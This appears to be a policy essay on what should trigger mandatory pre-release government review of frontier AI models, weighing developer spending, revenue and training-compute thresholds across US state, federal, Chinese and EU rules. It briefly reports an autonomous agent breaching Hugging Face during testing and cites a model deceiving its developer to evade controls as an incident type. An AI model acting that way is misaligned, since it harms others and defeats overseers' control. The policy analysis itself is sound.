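# What should trigger mandatory pre-release review of an AI model: the developer, the training compute, the capability or the reach of the release

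## What pre-release review is and what a trigger has to do

Pre-release review of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is an examination that a government, or an outside body it approves, must carry out before the developer releases the model. The model is the program at the core of an AI product. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer tunes on large amounts of data. Most proposals concern a fairly short list of dangers from frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. For example, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in the US House of Representatives on 10 November 2026. Under the bill, MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency (NSA) would check new models for capabilities that could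 enable serious cyber threats or help someone with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

Other industries have long had pre-release review. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, gives the example of medicines, which American companies must put through clinical trials under a Food and Drug Administration framework. The comparison is weaker because AI has many more products to review. New drugs are few and slow to make, so a regulator can require trials for all of them, but new AI models and altered copies of old ones appear all the time, and most are not dangerous.

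Review is also slow, and it needs people who are hard to find. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill gives the NSA 30 days to review each model, with a possible 30 more. According to Hatheway, most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. When Australia's government announced plans for mandatory independent evaluation in November 2026, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations cannot replace government reviewers because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

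A rule has to sort models before anyone has examined them. The best reason to review a model is that it is dangerous, but the review is meant to find out whether it is. The rule therefore needs a trigger, a criterion that brings a model or its developer under a duty, based on some fact about the model, its maker or its release that officials can check first. The trigger is separate from the standard that the model must then meet. A model can meet the trigger and pass the review easily, and if the trigger is broad, most models that meet it will.

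### The ladder of duties

Lawmakers attach very different duties to similar criteria, so an argument about triggers makes little sense until it is clear which duty is being triggered. The duties can be ranked by how demanding they are.

Public disclosure is the lowest level of review. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). No official has to read the report first. The next level is self-assessment, in which the developer tests its own model for dangers and records the results. The developer may also have to hand over the results. New York, for example, will require the largest developers to submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

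Illinois will require an independent outside audit every year from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, an overview of American frontier AI rules. But an annual compliance audit checks whether a company meets its obligations, and it need not coincide with the release of a model.

In government testing, officials get access to the model itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Testing alone doesn't give anyone the power to hold a model back. Hatheway criticized the White House's plans on this point in May 2026, arguing that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

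The strictest form of review requires approval before the developer can release the model. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill comes close to this, because deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

Strictly speaking, only the upper rungs of the ladder can be pre-release review, and only if the law makes them compulsory and requires them before release. A power to stop a model in an emergency is separate. Review needs a rule that sorts models in advance, but an emergency power does not, because officials use it on one particular model after something has alarmed them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which the company had released only days earlier. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). The FRONTIER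 Act, a bill before Congress, would create a standing emergency power over frontier models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Every trigger will catch some models that need no review (over-inclusion) and miss some that do (under-inclusion). The harm from over-inclusion depends on what the trigger requires. A needless disclosure wastes some staff time, while a needless approval procedure can keep a harmless product off the market for a month or two.

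As a rough way to weigh the trade-off, let *c* be the burden of mandatory review for each model it covers (staff, lost sales, users who wait), *D* the harm that review averts when a model is dangerous, and *p* the share of dangerous models in a class. Requiring review for that class is worthwhile when *p* × *D* > *c*, that is, when *p* > *c*/*D*.

To use invented numbers, if a disclosure costs $50,000 and averts $50 million of harm when the model is dangerous, requiring it is worth the cost once more than one model in 1,000 is dangerous. If a full review costs $5 million and averts $1 billion, the threshold rises to one in 200. In this example, the trigger for review should be narrower because review costs 100 times as much as disclosure but averts only 20 times as much harm, though this need not hold everywhere. *D* is also very hard to estimate, and anyone who estimates it high enough will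 want nearly everything reviewed.

The sum leaves out the effect of a queue. With so few reviewers, reviewing a harmless model takes a team away from a dangerous one. China's filing system for public AI services gives a rough idea of how many releases a broad trigger can catch. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 133 new services that completed the procedure in September and October 2026 (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). A Chinese filing is not the same as a 30-day examination by an intelligence agency, but if each of the 133 services needed such an examination, China would need about 65 review teams working continuously (133 × 30 days of work over 61 days). This excludes the 224 applications built on filed models, which went through a lighter registration.

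The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would let a developer deploy its model if the government fails to complete the review in time. A clause like that limits how long an overloaded agency can delay harmless models, but it also lets dangerous ones be released unexamined. If a trigger covers more models than the agency has capacity to review, the agency can therefore miss dangerous models that it would have caught under a narrower trigger.

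Under-inclusion is easiest to see after an incident. On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The bill deals with shutdown powers rather than review, but the problem of scope is the same. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so on a plain reading the bill would not have covered it.

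### What counts as release

Forms of release differ in how open they are. The most closed is internal use, where a developer uses a model for its own coding or research and nobody outside has access. A developer can also limit access to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 out of concern about the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities on its own, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). A wider form is a paid interface, usually called an API, through which customers' software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. Release to the general public, typically through a chat application, is wider still. The most open form is open-weight release, where the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone can download, run and alter the model.

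This way of thinking draws heavily on two papers. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argued that developers should stop treating release as handing over a copy. They could instead keep the model and let people use it, with controls on who uses it, for what, and how far they can modify it. The aim was to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available while preserving access for safe uses. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) replaced the choice between open and closed with six steps: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. She argued that each step involves a tradeoff, because more closed systems are easier to control but harder for outsiders to study and check.

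The developer keeps some control over the model until the last step, when it publishes the weights. Before then, it can monitor how people use the model, tighten the safeguards, close accounts or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with the most powerful version of Fable 5 after the Commerce Department's order. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies, so a late review is worth less for an open-weight release than at any earlier step.

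However, a model's openness is only loosely related to the size of its audience. A chat application can have hundreds of millions of users, while an obscure open-weight model can have a few hundred.

A rule that requires review "before release" therefore has to specify which step counts as release. China's filing rule covers companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not research or tools for a company's own staff, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide for companies on the filing rules. A rule triggered by the first outside user would have required review of Mythos Preview in April 2026, but one triggered by general availability would not have. Under the second rule, Anthropic could have kept offering the model to selected partners indefinitely without review.

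### Six tests for a trigger

Whatever duty it sets off, a trigger should do well on six tests.

1. It tracks risk. Models that meet it should be more dangerous, on the whole, than models that do not.
2. Officials can know it before release. A company's revenue last year is in its accounts. The number of people who will use its model next year is a forecast.
3. They can measure it, so that two people with the same facts get the same answer. China's rules are weak here. A company that merely calls a filed model needs only the lighter registration, while one that substantially retrains the model may need a full filing, and the Mondaq guide finds no public rule that fixes how much retraining is too much.
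4. It is hard to evade. New York adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own and counts later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) towards the computing total, which closes off two obvious ways round its thresholds.
5. It is cheap to apply. If it takes experts weeks of testing to find out whether a model meets the trigger, the trigger has become a review in its own right.
6. Someone can update it without a new statute, because a figure that picks out the frontier this year may pick out ordinary products in three years' time.

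These tests conflict. A trigger that tracks risk well tends to require a close look at the model, which is rarely cheap. A trigger that is easy to update can be harder to measure. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 leaves federal agencies to define the "covered frontier models" that may go through a voluntary government review, so they can change the definition as models change. But on 13 October, officials had still not published the resulting framework, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an open question. Outsiders therefore could not measure a model against the definition.

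The ladder helps somewhat with these conflicts. A cheap, crude trigger is good enough for a disclosure duty because its mistakes do little harm. A trigger for approval should above all track risk, even if sorting models that way takes money and time.

A law could use any of four kinds of trigger. A developer trigger depends on the company, for example its revenue or its spending on AI research. A compute trigger depends on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), as in the European Union's AI Act. A capability trigger depends on what testers have shown a model can do, or what they expect it to be able to do. A reach trigger depends on how many people or organisations have or will get access to the model. Lawmakers can also combine triggers. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost more than $100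 million in computing to train, and it would cover an operator offering such a system to others only if the operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

### The position in December 2026

China comes closest to requiring review before release. Public generative AI services there must complete a filing before launch, and 1,245 had done so by 31 October 2026. The filing covers matters such as training data, safety measures and content control, and it applies to ordinary chatbots as well as frontier models. Review is voluntary in the United States and the United Kingdom. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) notes that the UK's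 AI Security Institute evaluates frontier models before deployment, which it does by agreement with the developers. The European Union stops short of requiring review, but developers of the largest models must evaluate the models themselves and notify the European Commission. California, New York and Illinois don't require review either, and their laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate for independent evaluation of frontier models, but it has no draft law or thresholds yet, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

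Observers disagree about how voluntary the American scheme is in practice. Conner calls it "de facto" licensing, and *License To Model* describes a voluntary framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The Fable 5 order gives some support to this view, but it is only one case and concerned a model already on the market. The signatories of the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

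The Gottheimer–Lawler bill is in committee in Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and several of them want binding rules, but on 4 December AP found no clear consensus about which ideas could make it into final legislation (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). California published recommendations for further state safety laws on 18 November, including safety and security standards and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). China has also begun to control exports of AI technology. Since 16 October exporters have had to register before they transfer any of 40 newly listed technologies abroad, including AI models, while the commerce ministry decides which exports will need a licence (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese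 AI*, 2026).

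## The case for triggering on the developer

A developer trigger can use facts that are available before a model exists, such as the company's accounts, so officials can know in January whose releases they will have to review in June, without testing anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for such a trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They want the law to identify the large companies at the frontier by some fact about the company, and then to regulate each company's risky activities as a whole. They leave open how strict the duties should be, with options ranging from simple disclosure to the constant supervision that nuclear power plants get.

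### Why model properties make poor triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their argument with training compute, the trigger lawmakers had mostly used. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No research had found that models become dangerous at that point. The figure was a rough proxy for the generation of models that would follow GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept proxies, which the law uses all the time, but they think this one was already failing. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Part of the gain came from computation the model uses while answering, which a training figure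 leaves out. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training compute is hard to count and that states may count it differently.

A legislature could drop the proxy and name the dangerous property directly, such as a strong tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is too early for that. Researchers still disagree about which properties matter and how to measure them, and one purpose of regulating now is to find out. Dangerous properties are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to identify. And if discovering a dangerous capability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. This last objection matters a good deal for pre-release review, because governments still get much of their information about new models from the developers' own testing.

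Any rule that attaches to models also has to define when a model is new. Developers constantly fine-tune existing models, combine them and wrap them in other software. Under a strict definition, they would have to file again after every small adjustment, while under a loose one they could make important changes without filing. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the question by requiring a covered company to report at regular intervals on any major capability or dangerous tendency it had found in the models it was training, storing or running. Between reports, the company would disclose any big decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model.

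### Risk in a company's procedures

Some of the dangers Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about have little to do with a model's properties. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign state steals it and builds powerful models of its own. The developer might also hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch such people.

Other dangers come from using models together. In one of their examples, a company has a very capable autonomous agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such information. A reviewer who examined each model separately might reasonably pass both, even though only the company's internal controls prevent them from being used together.

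Ball and Ramakrishnan compare two kinds of American regulation. A medicine does not usually become riskier because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so the law regulates medicines one product at a time. A financial product can suddenly become risky when the bank's processes fail, so the law supervises banks and insurers largely as institutions, with duties that vary by size. They think a widely used AI system is closer to the financial product. People keep finding new ways to defeat its safeguards, so its safety depends on continuous monitoring.

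The argument that risk lies in a company's procedures is convincing about what the duties should cover, but weaker about what should trigger them. The ideal trigger would pick out companies with bad procedures, and regulators can't identify those from the size of a research budget. A large budget only suggests that the company has very capable models, so spending is a proxy for capability, as compute is, and arguably a less direct one. Its advantages are that it changes slowly and an accountant can check it.

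A developer trigger settles which companies the law covers, but not which of their releases need review. If every release counts, a large company's minor updates will fill the review queue. If only new models count, the law must define "new", which Ball and Ramakrishnan were trying to avoid. Their scheme of regular reports suits continuing supervision better than a review that each model must pass before release.

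### What a developer trigger could measure

In their sample wording, Ball and Ramakrishnan define a "covered frontier developer" as a person or company that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work on broad, general-purpose models, so an insurer's claims software would not count. Including planned spending would cover a newly funded laboratory before it had spent that much.

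They are open to other versions of the test, which could use a different sum, look only at spending on computing, or combine the two. They expect a spending threshold to need revision less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten American firms were at the frontier.

They also discuss a hybrid, in which training one very large model brings the whole company under the rules. They call it a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the weaknesses of a model trigger. Most American lawmakers have since chosen some version of it.

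### The revenue line in state law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "frontier developer" as a company of any size that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If its gross revenue is also above $500 million a year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more obligations. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year and includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Utah's HB 286 used the same two thresholds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), but it died in the state senate after the White House opposed it.

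Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the duties. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks and decides on deployment and internal use. Penalties reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

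The revenue threshold is easy to check, but it can miss a laboratory that builds very capable models for years before it sells much.

### From revenue to research spending in Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It kept the 10²⁶ test and the $500 million revenue line, which would have captured OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Companies above the line would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Unlike the state laws, the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue was above $50 million, so a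 company with less could have trained a model of any size without owing any of these duties.

Seven weeks later the sponsors moved the safety rules into a separate bill and changed the test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. All three require a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The upper two also depend on the company's finances over the preceding 36 months.

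| Tier | Company test, over 36 months and with affiliates | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency report before or at deployment; critical safety incidents reported within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Gross revenue above $50 million, and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit of compliance with it; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; registration with the Commerce Department |
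| Very large frontier developer | Gross revenue above $5 billion, and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the duties accumulate, so a very large developer must meet every duty in the table. The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the licensed verifier also judges whether the framework is good enough. The bill's text sorts developers by computation and money, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, described the bill as basing obligations on what a system can do.

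None of the tiers triggers pre-release review. A company can publish the transparency report on the day of launch, and it registers only its name, addresses, owners and contacts. The top tier comes closest, because a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. But a very large developer could still release a new model between assessments, before anyone outside the company has examined it.

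Two hypothetical companies illustrate the effect of switching from revenue to spending. The first earns $600 million a year and spends $300 million a year on AI development. The second earns $30 million a year and spends $700 million. Both have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the June draft, the first company is a large frontier developer and the second isn't covered. Under the July bill, the first drops to the lowest tier because it has spent $900 million in three years, while the second, with $90 million in revenue and $2.1 billion in spending over the same period, becomes a large frontier developer. The change shifts the burden from companies with high revenue to those that spend heavily on AI development, which is closer to where the risk is likely to be.

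In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin defended the change as a way to spare start-ups. He said that tying coverage to substantial research investment would let smaller innovators spend their time building technology. The bill's spending threshold of $1 billion over three years is nonetheless lower than Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample figure of $1 billion in one year. The threshold for licensed verification, however, rose between the June draft and the July bill. The draft required verification from $500 million in annual revenue, while the bill requires it only from $5 billion in revenue over three years, about $1.7 billion a year, together with $10 billion in spending.

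#### The 36-month window and affiliates

The bill recalculates the totals on the first day of each month, so a company can't leave a tier by holding back one year's spending or pushing an invoice past December. But the test reacts slowly to new companies. A laboratory that spends $50 million a month takes 20 months to reach $1 billion, and the bill doesn't count planned spending.

Spending includes all money spent on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the company records it. This wide definition leaves little room for accounting tricks. But money spent on safety testing also moves a company closer to the next tier, though the effect is probably small.

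Affiliates' revenue and spending count towards both totals. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled or commonly controlled through one. Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. That is presumably a drafting slip, but a company could exploit it. The bill's definitions also don't explain what counts as control, so it is unclear whether a cloud company with a large minority stake in a laboratory would be the laboratory's affiliate.

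The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them by regulation. If training became so cheap that companies spending $200 million could build dangerous models, Congress would have to pass another law to bring those companies into the upper tiers.

#### Trahan's revision

In November 2026 Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would widen incident reporting and override only less strict state laws. It would also require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement, where AI does most of the work of building its successors, and have it audited. Broadband Breakfast likewise reported that, according to Trahan's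 19 November summary, the bill would let more protective state laws stand. Neither the roundup nor Broadband Breakfast mentions a change to the spending tiers.

The July version would have displaced the core of the three state laws, including their revenue test. If stricter state laws survive, both tests could apply at once. The first hypothetical company above could then count as a large developer under California law but not under federal law. The duties on self-improvement would depend on what a company does, which is a better guide to risk than its budget but harder for officials to check from outside.

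### Four hard cases

A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, spend $2 billion a year and sell nothing. The state laws would treat it as an ordinary frontier developer, and the June draft would have left it out altogether. The FRONTIER Act would keep it in the lowest tier whatever it spends, because the bill's spending test, which seems designed for this case, also requires $50 million in revenue.

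A revenue test misses a company's first release, which is the one that pre-release review most needs to cover, even if a company with no sales has nothing to review before then. Suppose the laboratory launches a paid product on 10 March and takes in $60 million by the end of the month. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 April and then has 90 days to publish its safety framework. By that deadline, the public will have been using the model for more than three months.

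A spending test would easily close this gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording would cover the laboratory on its spending alone, as would the framework Anthropic published in June 2026. The framework covers a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in such a test because it binds well-funded rivals before they have any customers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft bill that Anthropic based on the framework weaker than the FRONTIER Act, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported. In the laboratory's case, however, the framework's test reaches further than the Act's.

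A small firm that builds on someone else's strong model is harder to deal with. It can fine-tune the model or distil it, which means training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs. The cost of the resulting model then depends on what you count. The Chinese company DeepSeek made one of its models by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on about a million worked examples of reasoning from a stronger DeepSeek model. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) estimates that the final training run cost under $1,000, and that all the research behind the model, at both companies, cost close to $1 billion.

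A developer trigger avoids the puzzle because it depends only on what the firm itself spent. A ten-person company that repeated DeepSeek's final step would fall far below any spending threshold, however capable the resulting model. The FRONTIER Act's compute test would treat such firms unevenly. The bill adds the compute used in fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so a firm that fine-tunes a model already above 10²⁶ operations may well become a frontier developer and have to produce a transparency report. A firm that distils the same model into a smaller one would probably have no obligations, because the bill doesn't mention the computation that went into a teacher model.

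The best reply is to put the duty on the company that made the strong model. The bill partly does this. Its examples of a "substantial modification", which requires a new risk assessment and transparency report, include enabling a new fine-tuning capability and releasing a model's weights. But this works only where the law covers the original developer and the developer knows what is happening. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a trigger aimed at the largest companies will not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread well behind the frontier. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else. They would spend heavily on making critical infrastructure more resilient and keep the developer trigger for the risks that remain specific to the frontier.

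A company could try to avoid review by splitting itself up so that no part crosses the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with this problem. Courts can look through a sham company to its owners, labour law can treat several firms as one integrated enterprise, and banking rules add together companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect any attempt to be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier. This seems right for a split that exists only on paper, provided that someone corrects the bill's definition of an affiliate.

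A developer trigger can miss a model that is sold to an independent company. Suppose a large developer sells a finished model to a company set up by some of its former researchers. The new company has no 36-month history of spending. It may not even be a frontier developer, because the bill applies that term to an entity that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A large developer must update its registration when it transfers ownership of a frontier model, so officials would learn of the sale, but the buyer could then release the model without even a transparency report. The obvious fix is to make the duties follow the model to its new owner, which would bring back part of a model trigger.

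The FRONTIER Act covers foreign developers on paper, since it applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", but proof and enforcement are difficult. American officials can't easily audit three years of research spending at a private company in Hangzhou, and it is unclear whether wages paid there count as spending "in interstate or foreign commerce". Where salaries and electricity are cheaper, the same spending threshold also corresponds to a more capable laboratory. The usual answer is to make compliance a condition of selling to American customers and to presume that a company exceeds the threshold until it shows otherwise. That gives officials leverage over a company that wants American revenue, but little over one that publishes open weights and doesn't want that revenue.

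### Sparing small firms

Appenzeller and Perault write for the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, so they have a stake in which developers the rules cover. They are concerned about start-ups, which they call "Little Tech". Large platforms already employ the lawyers and accountants needed to comply with complicated rules, while a start-up has to pay for them with money from product development. They expect this to concentrate the market and leave consumers with less choice.

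They argue that thresholds based on development will not spare start-ups, because AI start-ups have to spend heavily to compete. Many small developers will exceed even a $100 million training-cost threshold if the rule counts spending before the final training run. By their estimate, data, experiments and failed attempts before that run make up as much as 90% of a model's true cost. Costs are also hard to assign. If one company spends $10 million fine-tuning a model on which another spent $40 million, it isn't clear what the first company's model cost. Revenue, unlike development spending, comes once a company has customers and can afford to comply.

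The objection about assigning costs is sound against a rule based on the cost of a model, but much weaker against one based on a company's total annual spending, because a company knows what it has paid out. The remaining disagreement is about companies with a lot of investors' money and few customers. a16z sees such a company as a start-up that needs room to grow, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would class it as a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act, which joins its conditions with "and", is closer to the first view, and Anthropic's framework, which uses "or", is closer to the second.

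The level of the threshold matters as much as its type. Appenzeller and Perault mention two possible templates, a $550 billion cutoff from a congressional bill on online platforms and a $100 billion revenue threshold from a Texas proposal. They criticise a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold for catching too many start-ups. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned anywhere near $100 billion in 2025, so a threshold at that level would have exempted both, even though they are hard to describe as Little Tech and are among the companies most likely to build a dangerous model.

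The basic objection to such exemptions is that they depend on a company's size and not on the danger of its model. Harm is just as serious for the people who suffer it when the developer is small. In the earlier rule of thumb, officials can partly judge from a company's revenue how easily it can bear the burden of review (*c*), but they can learn very little from it about how likely the company's model is to be dangerous (*p*) or how much harm review would avert (*D*).

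Appenzeller and Perault's argument is strongest for safety frameworks, audits and filings, where much of the burden is paperwork that takes a small company as much work as a large one. It is weaker for an examination by government staff, where the main burden on the developer is delay. Delay can still hurt a small firm more, since a start-up with six months of cash can't easily wait the 60 days that the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would allow. But a government could deal with that by reviewing small firms first or paying for their preparation, without exempting them from review.

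For now, exempting small firms probably reduces safety only a little, because frontier systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build and few small firms have one. The exemption also keeps scarce reviewers on the companies where they are most useful, which Ball and Ramakrishnan count among the main benefits of a high threshold. So the dispute depends largely on how quickly dangerous capabilities become cheap. If a firm can develop them for $20 million, a spending threshold of $1 billion will miss most of the companies that need review, and so will a revenue threshold.

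Large firms carry most of the burden under any of these rules. In return, the July version of the FRONTIER Act offered them one national standard in place of several state ones. Trahan's revision would remove much of that benefit because stricter state laws would still apply. Tiers also make the change in obligations less abrupt for a growing company. The company still has a reason to stop at $990 million in spending, but crossing $1 billion at first requires only a framework, a yearly audit and registration. The licensed verification requirement applies only much later.

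### Whether a safety record should count

If the risk lies partly in a company's procedures, its record of accidents and near misses is more direct evidence than its budget. The federal proposals use such evidence only to adjust duties that already apply, not to decide which companies are covered. Under the June draft, the director of the federal testing centre could order extra audits after a critical safety incident, according to Future of Privacy Forum. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed verifier decides how often to report beyond the six-monthly minimum, based on how severe the risks are and how they are changing.

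There are good reasons to be cautious about judging a developer by its record. A new company has no record. Serious incidents are rare, so a clean record over two or three years may mean little. A company with more models in use will have more incidents even if it is careful. Some incidents are found only if the developer looks for them. The bill's list includes a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, and a company with poor monitoring would never notice that. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to capability triggers applies here too, because a company that expects an incident to bring it under review has a reason to keep quiet about it.

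These objections apply mainly to excusing a company because of a good record, and less to adding duties because of a bad one. The largest developers would already be covered because of their size, so a bad record would change little about their coverage, though it could determine which of their releases officials examine first. It would matter more for smaller developers. A firm with $200 million in spending that lost control of a model could have to submit its next release for review, even though it would fall below any spending threshold. Information about such incidents would often be available because the FRONTIER Act requires every frontier developer, however small, to report critical safety incidents. The penalty for hiding an incident would have to be clearly worse than the review that follows from reporting one.

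## The case for triggering on training compute

Even the developer triggers in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act start from a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Biden first put that figure into force in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which required companies to notify the government of models they were training above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

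In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make a detailed case for using training compute as the trigger. They argue first that capability increases with compute. Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss (roughly, its error in predicting text) falls as training compute grows. Models with lower loss usually do better at practical tasks.

Developers can also estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because large runs tie up tens of thousands of chips and companies therefore plan them in detail. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, proposes that developers notify officials when they commit resources to the main run. That could give a review team months to prepare.

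Compute is fairly hard to fake. With the same methods, a developer that trains with less compute gets a weaker model, whereas it might lower its score on a particular benchmark without weakening the model much. A company that rents out chips can confirm how many a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or model design. Undeclared runs are harder to find, and Erben and colleagues discuss whistleblower protection and the monitoring of large computing clusters as ways to detect them. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That is plausible for a company with American staff and customers, but less so for a foreign one with its own data centre.

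The trigger also spares most small developers from review. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10²⁵. These figures assume a low rental price and leave out the cost of staff and earlier experiments.

### A filter for further scrutiny

Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but all three correlations are imperfect, and Heim and Koessler don't claim that compute measures danger. Some abilities appear in jumps while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. If, for illustration, each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5 (0.8³), and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk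 between models.

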